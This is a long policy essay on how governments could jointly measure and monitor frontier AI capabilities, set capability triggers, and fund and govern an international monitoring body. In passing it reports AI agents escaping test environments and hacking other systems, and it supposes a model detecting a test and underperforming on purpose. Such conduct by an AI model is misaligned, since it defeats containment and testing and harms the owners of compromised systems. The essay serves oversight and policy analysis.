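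The seismologists' two levels of data are a good template for tiered access. Every member could receive the scores for every model and request transcripts only when a result looked alarming or implausible. Deciding who may see the transcripts is difficult because a full record of a successful cyberattack, unlike a full recording of an earthquake, could do harm. The 1959 argument about whose staff to trust would probably start again. I expect this arrangement would work among allies long before it worked between the United States and China.

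If each state tested its own models, the main problem would be whether it reported the results honestly. The Moscow modelling centre posed a similar problem because it ran its calculations on secret Soviet data, but stations downwind offered a rough check. AI has no such stations, but two other checks could partly replace them. Both states could first test the same downloadable model to show that they apply the method in the same way. Each could also retest the other's models after release. If China had reported a score of 40% for a model before release and American testers later got 60%, the Americans could ask for an explanation. Better prompting might explain one or two such gaps, but probably not repeated ones. Neither check would cover models that a government or company never releases, which may be the ones that matter most.

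Work on safety measures can expose secrets, even though it avoids the question of who is ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes Ding's study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that the more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because explaining it risked revealing sensitive information. It would be safer to begin with simple matters, such as how to report an incident or grade a model's refusals, than with the software that guards a company's most advanced models. But this work would produce few of the capability measurements that negotiators would need to set thresholds.

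Remote monitoring requires the least trust between rivals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that would track power-grid data, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing use, with on-site inspections when the data look unusual. A very large data centre is hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that the largest training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. It also describes a way to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip answers too slowly, it may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor can detect this without learning anything about the content of the work.

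However, power use, like computing power, is a poor guide to what a model can do. A data centre that serves millions of customers may also look much like one that is training a new model. A developer that spread its training over many small sites would be harder to spot, much as a bomb is harder to detect when it explodes in an underground cavity. Governments could use remote signs to decide where to look, but they would still need one of the other arrangements to find out what was there.

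### Reasons to join

Less intrusive methods make it easier for rivals to join, but rivals also need to gain something from joining. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA supports its members' peaceful nuclear programmes, and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests access to advanced chips as the equivalent for AI. Only countries whose AI regulation passed international checks would be allowed to import them.

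A monitoring body that offered chips in return for compliance might attract many smaller states. China would probably find the offer less attractive, because it would have to accept outside checks to obtain chips that American export controls deny it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. The monitoring body could meet the same objection.

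The superpowers' shared interest in keeping the bomb from others suggests a better proposal for AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals or terrorists to have AI that can help them build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Both could start by testing what downloadable models can help such people do. Those models are already public, so neither government would have to reveal how strong its best systems are, and the two could practise on them as the seismologists did on earthquakes. They would still have to leave the most hazardous results out of what they publish.

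## Could measurements lead to commitments fast enough?

If the United States and China began testing downloadable models together next year, they would still have to turn the results into commitments, and companies would keep building stronger models during the negotiations. European governments agreed on the Air Convention two years after EMEP began, and on their first cuts eight years after it began. Frontier models change within months, whereas sulphur dioxide stayed the same throughout those years.

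### Eight years, counted in doublings

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment and colleagues. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) cited a slower estimate, a doubling every four to seven months for certain software tasks.

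| Period | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, the gap between yearly reports | 3.3 doublings, 10 times | 3 doublings, 8 times | 1.7 doublings, 3 times |
| Two years, from EMEP to the convention | 6.7 doublings, 100 times | 6 doublings, 64 times | 3.4 doublings, 11 times |
| Eight years, from EMEP to the first agreed cuts | 27 doublings, 100 million times | 24 doublings, 17 million times | 14 doublings, 13,000 times |

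These figures illustrate scale and are not a forecast. The longest horizon METR reported in November was 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would bring it to 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work, and a test of that length is at least imaginable. A hundred-million-fold increase would mean more than a million years of work, which is too long for anyone to write a test.

The trend may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have focused their training. Naam reports that the length of the tasks OpenAI's models handle inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

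A single reading can also mislead. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, Cotra thought that guess was much too low. METR's November figure was close to the January guess, though it came from a different and harder set of tasks.

Even at the Panel's slowest rate, models would handle tasks eleven times as long after two years. The eight-year figure also understates the delay, because it stops when governments signed the first sulphur protocol, which took effect in 1987 and gave them until 1993 to make the cuts.

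A faster monitoring body would not help much, because measuring took up little of the time before governments made commitments. The OECD project had established by 1977 that sulphur crossed borders, and the seismologists who met in Geneva in 1958 finished their report in under two months. The UN Panel published its first report four months after its experts first met. The European governments spent most of the time before their commitments arguing over who should pay, and better instruments would not have shortened that argument much.

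### The evidence dilemma

The UN Panel's evidence dilemma is that clear evidence about AI may arrive too late for governments to use. Part of the problem is that reports age. At METR's rate, a yearly report could be 3.3 doublings (about tenfold) behind just before the next one comes out. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that the Panel's working groups publish twice a year, with extra reports on urgent topics. Publishing twice a year would reduce the largest lag to about threefold.

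Evidence of harm comes later than evidence of capability. Testers can find out that a model can break into a practice network before anyone has used it in a crime, but they can't count the crimes until criminals have the model. West Germany acted on sulphur after its forests were visibly damaged, and it could still reduce the damage by cutting emissions. But the developer of a downloadable model can't monitor what people do with it or take it back, so a government that waited for proof of harm might have nothing left to regulate.

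When the Panel published its report, António Guterres said "the science is here" and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). They can both be right, because the evidence may be good enough to justify action but too poor to show where a limit should lie.

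The Panel considers the dilemma serious "but not insurmountable". It recommends more realistic tests, methods for looking inside models, and continued measurement after release. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. These are good ideas, but while they would produce evidence sooner, they do less to speed up agreement. A government that wants to delay can also ask for more research, as Britain's electricity board did in the 1980s.

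### Rules first

The European Union legislated early. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

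The best argument for making rules first is that rules can produce the measurements. A regulator that can demand access doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but a body set up to measure first would depend on it for every unreleased model, unless national laws required companies to give access.

But the EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to these powers, and the law may not cover the riskiest stage of development. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations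 as soon as that month.

Others want international rules first. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Any developer that trains a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of the model and of the company's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

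There is no agreed compute threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the first one anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some of that spread must come from different attitudes to risk, but it also shows how little the evidence constrains the choice. Better algorithms would make any fixed number obsolete. One proposal has the parties meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and Heim and Koessler think revisions might be necessary every couple of months.

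The power to pause also depends on tests that cannot yet show a model to be safe, as Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged. If a government must prove that a model is dangerous, the developer can carry on while evidence is missing. Miotti and Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, would instead make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety" before continuing. This would largely solve the timing problem for regulators, who would no longer have to prove danger before the technology advanced further. But it would also give the leading AI countries a strong reason not to sign, since on present knowledge hardly any developer could prove that a much stronger model was safe.

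### Crisis first, with the treaty already written

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that the leading powers will accept binding limits in ordinary times. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training methods. A crisis could change this by shortening deadlines and weakening vetoes. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks.

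Wilkinson and colleagues advise preparing for a crisis by drafting the treaties now. Each draft would set out the scope, main obligations and outline of enforcement, in modules that governments could match to whatever had gone wrong. Their example is a US-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, which was ready for years before governments were willing to adopt it in Kigali in 2016. No sudden disaster forced them to adopt it, so the example supports having a draft ready more than it supports expecting a crisis.

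Crises also do not reliably lead to international reform. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts but led to little lasting international reform, because governments disputed its origin, politicised the experts and blamed one another. WannaCry, a ransomware attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, changed how Britain handles cyberattacks but led to very little international governance. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting reform if the harm is undeniable, affects all the major powers alike, and occurs in a field with respected experts and working institutions. If an American model caused a disaster in China, the harm would not be shared, and the two governments might well draw opposite lessons.

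A disaster bad enough to change minds in both Washington and Beijing might also be irreparable. Still, people who expect governments to act only after a crisis have good reason to want shared monitoring beforehand, because in the paper's case studies the response worked best where monitoring, expertise and institutions already existed.

### Measuring and binding together

Under a hybrid framework convention of the kind Villalobos and Maas favour, governments would set up the monitoring and accept a few specific duties from the first day, leaving the harder limits to later protocols. The obvious candidates are duties that governments can accept without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, such as reporting serious incidents, announcing very large training runs and letting institutes test new models.

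Such duties would also improve the data. Incident counts are poor largely because companies choose what to disclose, and testers need permission to see unreleased models. A treaty duty could fix both problems in the countries that joined.

Governments could make stricter limits conditional. Scholefield and colleagues summarise a plan by Cass-Beggs and colleagues that would ban the riskiest systems only until adequate safety and control mechanisms became available. Governments could agree to such a ban without agreeing on when those mechanisms will exist.

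The weakness of negotiating monitoring and commitments together is that each duty gives some government a reason to stay out. Britain and West Germany signed the Air Convention in 1979 because it contained no targets. A combined negotiation can also delay monitoring, the easier part, until governments agree on commitments. EMEP's stations were sampling rain two years before the convention existed, and they might have started much later if the founders had insisted on settling the monitoring and the convention together.

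### Companies that slow themselves down

Companies can act faster than parliaments. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warn that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They say that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, building on existing work to monitor new models.

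Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

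Anthropic has also acted alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. For the legislation, Amodei suggests that developers wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

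Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about 75 days after Opus 4.5, which allows a rough estimate of what such waits could achieve. If every generation took 75 days and each wait added its full length, a 14-day wait would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 4.3 months. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to between 6.5 and 7.9 months, near or just beyond the slow end of the UN Panel's estimate. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. A single six-week postponement would delay later models by six weeks without changing the growth rate.

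Voluntary restraint also depends on what rivals do. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits alone could soon lose its lead. His answer is a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract the best staff and competitors then copy them. This may well work for practices that demand little of a company, but it is less convincing for delay, because a competitor can gain more by not copying it.

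In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares the worry about a commercial race but asks whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic's motives matter less if a law binds every company equally and outsiders do the measuring. In any case, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

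### Agreeing the response in advance

All these sequences leave a gap between a worrying result and an agreed response. A pre-agreed trigger shortens that gap because governments negotiate earlier. They choose a capability threshold and settle what they will do when a model crosses it, before they know when that will happen. Once a model crosses it, they only have to confirm the result, which might take weeks.

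Triggers can also help governments reach agreement despite some disagreements about the future. Suppose one government expects AI to reach a dangerous level of hacking skill next year and another thinks it will take twenty years. They would probably never agree on a limit for today's models. But they could agree to the same trigger, because the first government gets the protection it wants and the second expects the trigger to restrict nothing for a long time.

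AI companies already do something similar. The UN Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds. But each developer sets its own thresholds, and no outside body checks them using a standard method. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define trigger conditions for their own emergency powers too. An international trigger would need a common threshold and test.

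The main risk is that governments break their promise when a test result requires them to act. They might dispute the test, as American and Soviet scientists disputed seismic signals in 1959. It would help if the agreement fixed the test and its scoring rules beforehand, and if the response began automatically unless a large majority voted to suspend it. A government that wanted to avoid responding would then have to persuade the others rather than simply delay.

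### A worked example

The following trigger is made up, but it has the parts that a real one would need.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of secret hacking tasks that a model completes on a practice network |
| Threshold | 50% |
| Margin of error | About 10 percentage points either way on a first test of 100 tasks |
| Confirming test | If the model scores 44% or more, a second institute runs 300 new tasks within 14 days |
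| Response | If it scores 48% or more on those, the developer gives it only to vetted security teams for 90 days while software makers fix the flaws it finds |
| Review date | The trigger lapses after 12 months unless the parties renew it |

Both cut-offs lie below 50% because chance can push a dangerous model's score below its true level. Lower cut-offs also make it more likely that a harmless model is held back. Suppose one model would complete 40% of all such tasks in the long run, which is harmless by this standard, and another would complete 55%, which is dangerous. Holding back the first model is a false alarm, and letting the second through is a miss.

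| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, respond at 50% | 3% | 13% |
| 100 tasks, respond at 44% | 24% | 1% |
| 100 tasks with a cut-off of 44%, then 300 new tasks with a cut-off of 48% | Under 0.1% | 2% |

With a single test, governments can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose they test ten such harmless models for every dangerous one. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 44% would then, on average, cause about two more false alarms and prevent about an eighth of a miss per dangerous model tested. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 17 times as much damage as a false alarm.

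A false alarm would delay the developer by three months, perhaps erasing its whole lead, and would make the next alarm less credible. A miss could give criminals a tool that works against hospitals and power companies before those organizations have fixed their software. A factor of 17 doesn't seem excessive for a model that could shut down a power grid, but governments and companies would surely argue about it.

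The confirming test makes both errors rare, so this argument matters much less. But the test delays about a quarter of the harmless models by two weeks.

However, adding tasks reduces only random error. If testers give the model poor tools, or the model detects the test and underperforms, the score will be too low whether they use 100 tasks or 300. The agreement should therefore let any party reopen a result by showing that a better set-up raises the score.

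When capabilities grow fast, even a large systematic error in measuring them shifts the date of a trigger by only a few months. Suppose governments used METR's time horizon as the indicator and it doubled every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler found a possible error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons, which would set off the trigger a little over four months early or late. ErnestScribbler also found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, which shifts the date by two months at most. Governments could tolerate errors of that size if they set the threshold somewhat low. They could do little with a reading like the one for Claude Opus 4.6, because its range of 5.3 to 66 hours includes almost any threshold worth choosing.

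The review date matters for the same reason. After a year of tenfold growth, many models might pass the old test, including some that anyone can download. Holding back one more would then achieve little.

### Can a capability threshold replace a critical load?

European negotiators had a chain of evidence linking sulphur emissions to trout deaths, but there is no agreed way to predict from an AI model's test score how much harm it will do. The harm also depends on the developer's safeguards, who uses the model and how well the victims defend themselves. The harm from acid rain was somewhat similar in that it depended on whether the rain fell on limestone or granite, but geologists could map the rock once and rely on the map. Nobody has a map of the world's badly defended computers, and it would need updating every week.

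Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer hard biology questions and still be no use to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from a result that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial in which a model helped non-experts through the steps of making a bioweapon. A threshold based on such a trial would be more closely tied to the harm than one based on exam questions, but slower and more expensive to apply.

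Critical loads also depended partly on judgment. The link between soil chemistry and dying trees was uncertain, and governments had to choose how much of the land to protect. Governments could likewise set a threshold for AI without an exact curve, and say openly that they chose it as a matter of caution.

Critical loads also helped divide the necessary cuts among countries, because deposition adds up and a model could calculate the division with the lowest cost. Capability thresholds can't be used this way because capabilities don't add up. If the United States and China each have a model just below the threshold, there is no combined total to divide, and one country can't cut more so that the other can cut less. Governments can use thresholds to decide when to act, but not to set national quotas like those that made the sulphur protocols work.

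### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to back them with strong enforcement. The journalist Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, presented this Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN.

Some of the suggested red lines would forbid a particular use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Governments could agree to those without measuring any model's abilities. Others would forbid systems with certain abilities, such as copying themselves without human approval, and those would need tests and thresholds.

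By 5 December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement, though they had moved closer to discussing one. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc. Wilkinson and colleagues want red lines too, but as part of the treaty drafts that governments would keep ready for a crisis.

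On 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework within a year, in effect setting a new deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Together, these requests would amount to developing shared monitoring and rules in parallel. The summit's own call to action was mainly about investment in AI for poorer countries. At METR's rate, time horizons will have grown about tenfold by Guterres's deadline.

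## Who would run, pay for and oversee an AI monitoring body?

Even if governments agreed on a framework by Guterres's deadline, somebody would still have to hire the testers, pay them and decide who sees the results. Poor choices could discredit even good measurements. American officials would probably distrust a laboratory that depended on Chinese money, and critics of the industry would distrust one that depended on OpenAI's.

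### What testing might cost

There seems to be no published figure for the cost of testing one frontier model thoroughly, but other budgets give a rough scale. DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, plans to spend £60 million (roughly $80 million) a year on the AI Security Institute until 2029/30. EMEP's shared centres cost far less, probably no more than a few million dollars a year, because each country pays for its own stations.

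A monitoring body with $100 million a year would have about a quarter more than one British institute. It might spend much of that on people's time. Paying skilled workers $150 an hour to attempt 100 tasks of 40 hours each, with three people on each task, would cost $1.8 million. But if time horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, the body would need 400-hour tasks a year later, costing $18 million, and 4,000-hour tasks the year after that, costing $180 million. It would soon have to stop timing people on whole tasks and estimate the times instead, which is less accurate.

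Biology trials would add to the body's costs. A trial with 600 volunteers would cost $1.2 million in wages if each were paid $50 an hour for 40 hours, and the body might want several trials a year.

### Gifts, dues or a levy

Governments and foundations can give money without waiting for a treaty. The UN Panel depends partly on such gifts, and the UN General Assembly also encourages companies to contribute, as long as they do so publicly. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the Panel named its donors in July but gave no amounts or conditions. They say this omission is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, but they want donors to pay into a common pool so that nobody can match a government's money to a particular finding. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline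 Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gifts can also stop at any time. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* calls predictable resources a precondition for trust. A monitoring body needs them even more than a panel does. If the Panel misses a report, it can write a longer one the next year, but nobody can go back and test the previous year's unreleased models.

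Compulsory dues are steadier. Each party to EMEP owes a share of its budget, which UNECE (2008) calculates from the UN scale of assessments. That scale sets each state's percentage of the UN's regular budget, based mainly on national income, with reductions for poor and indebted states. No state pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%. The table applies the current percentages (UN General Assembly, *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses*, 2024) to a $100 million budget. The last two columns show what would happen if the United States left and the other members covered its share.

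| Payer | Share of the UN scale | Yearly bill | Bill without the US, no ceiling | Bill without the US, 22% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $22.0m | – | – |
| China | 20.004% | $20.0m | $25.6m | $22.0m |
| Japan | 6.930% | $6.9m | $8.9m | $9.3m |
| Germany | 5.692% | $5.7m | $7.3m | $7.7m |
| UK | 3.991% | $4.0m | $5.1m | $5.4m |
| France | 3.858% | $3.9m | $4.9m | $5.2m |
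| All others | 37.525% | $37.5m | $48.1m | $50.5m |

If nobody covered the American share, the body would lose $22 million, more than Japan, Germany, Britain and France pay together. If the remaining members covered it in proportion to their own shares, China would pay over a quarter of the budget, which would be unlikely to encourage the United States to return. Keeping the 22% ceiling would avoid that, but the bills of the remaining members other than China would rise by about a third.

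Something like this already happens in the biodiversity convention, which the United States never joined. Algeria's share of that convention's budget is 0.113%, which is 30% higher than its 0.087% share on the UN scale (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025). But judging by what Algeria pays, the yearly budget is only about $14 million, so the extra cost to each member is small.

The United States could plausibly leave a monitoring body. When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel, an American diplomat said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Members can also stay but pay late. The General Assembly urges states to pay in full, on time and without conditions, and a state that falls two years behind can lose its vote, but UNECE's budget notes for EMEP still list unpaid contributions.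 A monitoring body could protect itself with a reserve of $22 million, enough to replace its largest payer's contribution for a year.

Developers could pay through a levy. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that the top AI companies each put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025 that would have been $10 million to $50 million per company, in the same range as a large American company's audit fees. At this rate, $200 billion of spending would bring in $100 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, so that no company could hire its own. Koivula and Tlaie cite the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud there.

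An advantage of the levy is that its income would grow with the industry. But a company could leave a voluntary fund after a bad result, and a compulsory levy would need national laws, above all in the United States and China. A levy on capital spending would also raise little from a developer that rents its data centres. A levy on everything a developer spends on computing power, rented or owned, would be harder to avoid.

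Dues seem best for funding the permanent staff, who must be able to publish results that a company dislikes. A levy could pay for testing particular models, since the cost of testing rises with the number of models. Dues and a levy would both take years to set up, so the first money would have to come from gifts and the institutes' own budgets.

### Who should belong

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue for including every state. They count 118 countries that take no part in existing international AI governance initiatives, and more than 150 that have no major AI computing hub. These countries would live with the effects of models that others build and test. Membership would cost the poorest of them little, since the minimum share of a $100 million budget is $1,000.

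But universal bodies tend to be slow. Many governments worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its dangers, and Pouget and colleagues warn that a wider scope gives members more to disagree about. A universal body also could not show the full record of a successful cyberattack to all of its nearly 200 member governments, so most would have to accept some results on trust.

A body open only to states with frontier developers would consist of the United States, China and perhaps a few others. It would cover almost all frontier models and be small enough for its members to negotiate directly, but they could also block each other, as the nuclear powers did in 1959. Other states would have to trust reports on AI written by governments with a commercial interest in selling it.

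The third possibility is a small founding group that others may join. Sweden and its allies formed such a group, the 30% Club, when wider talks on sulphur were moving too slowly, and a year later its target was in a treaty. Byrne thinks it may be better for a core group to go ahead than for everyone to wait for standards that might never come. The case is stronger for measurement, because a few institutes can test every released model in the world without anyone's permission, whereas a few countries cutting their own sulphur could not clean the air over the rest of Europe.

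Small groups have two drawbacks. First, each member has to pay a larger share of the budget. If the six governments that signed the Paris declaration in November split $100 million in the proportions of the UN scale, France would owe about $44 million and Canada $29 million. A $10 million budget would be much easier for them to fund. Second, the founders write the rules without the countries that join later. Pouget and colleagues made this complaint about the first International AI Safety Report, because the British government alone had set its procedures. China would probably make the same complaint about a body that America's allies designed.

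The founders could reduce that resentment by leaving some decisions open. For example, they could promise that any state may join once its institute has run the common tests and published the results, and that members will vote again on the choice of tests every two years. It seems best to start with a small group of willing institutes that do the measuring, and to have the UN Panel explain the results to all the UN's members.

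### Distance from governments

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sees a dilemma in every body that brings science to governments. If governments are too closely involved, nobody trusts the science, but if they are shut out completely, they may ignore it. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he describes how this dilemma divided the UN Panel's founders. The developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel, and they largely got their way. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

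The climate panel, by contrast, has governments approve its summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown it later. But the process is slow, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Pouget and colleagues also mention accusations that the panel has described the effects of warming too optimistically in order to reach a compromise.

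Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Under their Oxford design, which the General Assembly did not adopt, 15 to 20 experts would write the yearly report and a council of 40 states would review it. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 states, so a single government could not hold up a finding. But the council would also have to approve the whole report by two-thirds, so 14 states could block it, and the experts might soften passages to win their approval.

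A monitoring body could avoid much of this problem, because governments could settle their disagreements before anyone knew the scores. Their representatives would approve the budget, the list of tests and the scoring rules once a year. The staff would then publish each result on a fixed date without asking permission, and governments could add comments but not change the numbers. Governments would still argue about what a score meant, but it would be better for them to do that at the UN Panel, away from the people who run the tests.

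Someone also has to write the rules of procedure. At the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of member governments decides how to handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and reach decisions. Oweke reports that governments could not agree on such details for the UN Panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the details to the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. These members must write the rules and then apply them to their colleagues and themselves, while producing a yearly report. The European Union (2025), by contrast, specified how its own scientific panel on AI sets its rules. Members adopt them by simple majority, on a proposal by the secretariat, and review them at least every two years.

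The choice of secretariat also matters because UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Oweke says governments did not want the UN's digital office alone to support the Panel. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but Tucker and colleagues would still like a clear firewall because the digital office has its own policy agenda.

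### Distance from companies

Four of the UN Panel's 40 experts have their main jobs at American technology firms, according to Oweke. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who works at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to humanitarian work, health and sustainability. Members must disclose their interests, but the resolution doesn't bar them from working for a developer.

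Other bodies are stricter. The EU regulation says its panel's experts should be independent of every provider of AI systems. Morse and colleagues would exclude current employees of companies and governments, and their well-paid consultants, from the main expert committee, but would allow former employees to serve. They would allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group, since people in the industry know most about what the models can do.

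The stricter rule should apply to anyone who scores a test. An expert from Google could explain how to get the best performance out of a model, but should not help decide whether Google's own model has crossed a threshold. Banning current employees would not be enough. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about testers who own shares in a former employer or hope to work for a developer later. The body could make staff sell such shares and wait, say, a year before joining a developer they had tested. It would then have to pay well enough to hire people on those terms, which is another reason for steady funding.

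Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing committee on conflicts of interest that could exclude members from particular discussions. They also want each member to make a detailed public declaration of interests, following the European Medicines Agency, which keeps such declarations in a searchable database. The climate panel's experts declare their interests confidentially. Public declarations would suit an AI monitoring body better, because its critics will include governments and companies with the staff to look for hidden ties.

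National loyalties are a conflict of interest too. When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel, Ukraine raised concerns about an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Disclosure forms would not settle such concerns, but having institutes from rival states repeat each other's tests would probably do more to address them.

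Pay also affects who can take part. AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* notes that the UN Panel's members receive no payment, which could make it hard to recruit experts from poorer countries whose employers are short of money. People with rich employers can more easily afford to serve, and many of the rich employers in AI are technology companies.

### One laboratory or many

A central laboratory would test every model with the same staff, prompts and software, which would remove many of the differences that complicate the Network's joint exercises. It could also build one very secure site for unreleased models. But the host country would control who could enter, and the site would be an obvious target for spies. The laboratory would also have to hire from a small pool of experts, many of whom already work for national institutes.

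EMEP kept the monitoring stations national and shared only the coordination and modelling. An AI version would leave testing to the institutes and fund a small centre to send them all the same model and questions, compare their results and investigate any discrepancies. Governments would be more likely to believe figures that their own experts had helped to produce. If a member left, the others would lose one institute instead of the whole laboratory. But the arrangement would depend heavily on the centre. The convention's forest and lake programmes had national networks without steady central funding, and they struggled to make their results comparable.

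The main published plans say little about who would do the testing.

| | Pouget and colleagues, 2024 | Morse and colleagues, 2025 | Camelli and de Mooij, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A broad UN report every few years, and a separate yearly report on advanced AI | One yearly UN report, based on half-yearly reports by four working groups | A negotiated roadmap with six annexes, including a framework for evaluating frontier models |
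| Role of governments | Help write the UN report and leave the yearly one mainly to scientists | A council of 40 states approves the experts and the final report | Negotiate the text over 24 months |
| Source of test results | Published research, companies, governments and others | Existing work, including that of national institutes | The UN Panel, regulators and companies |

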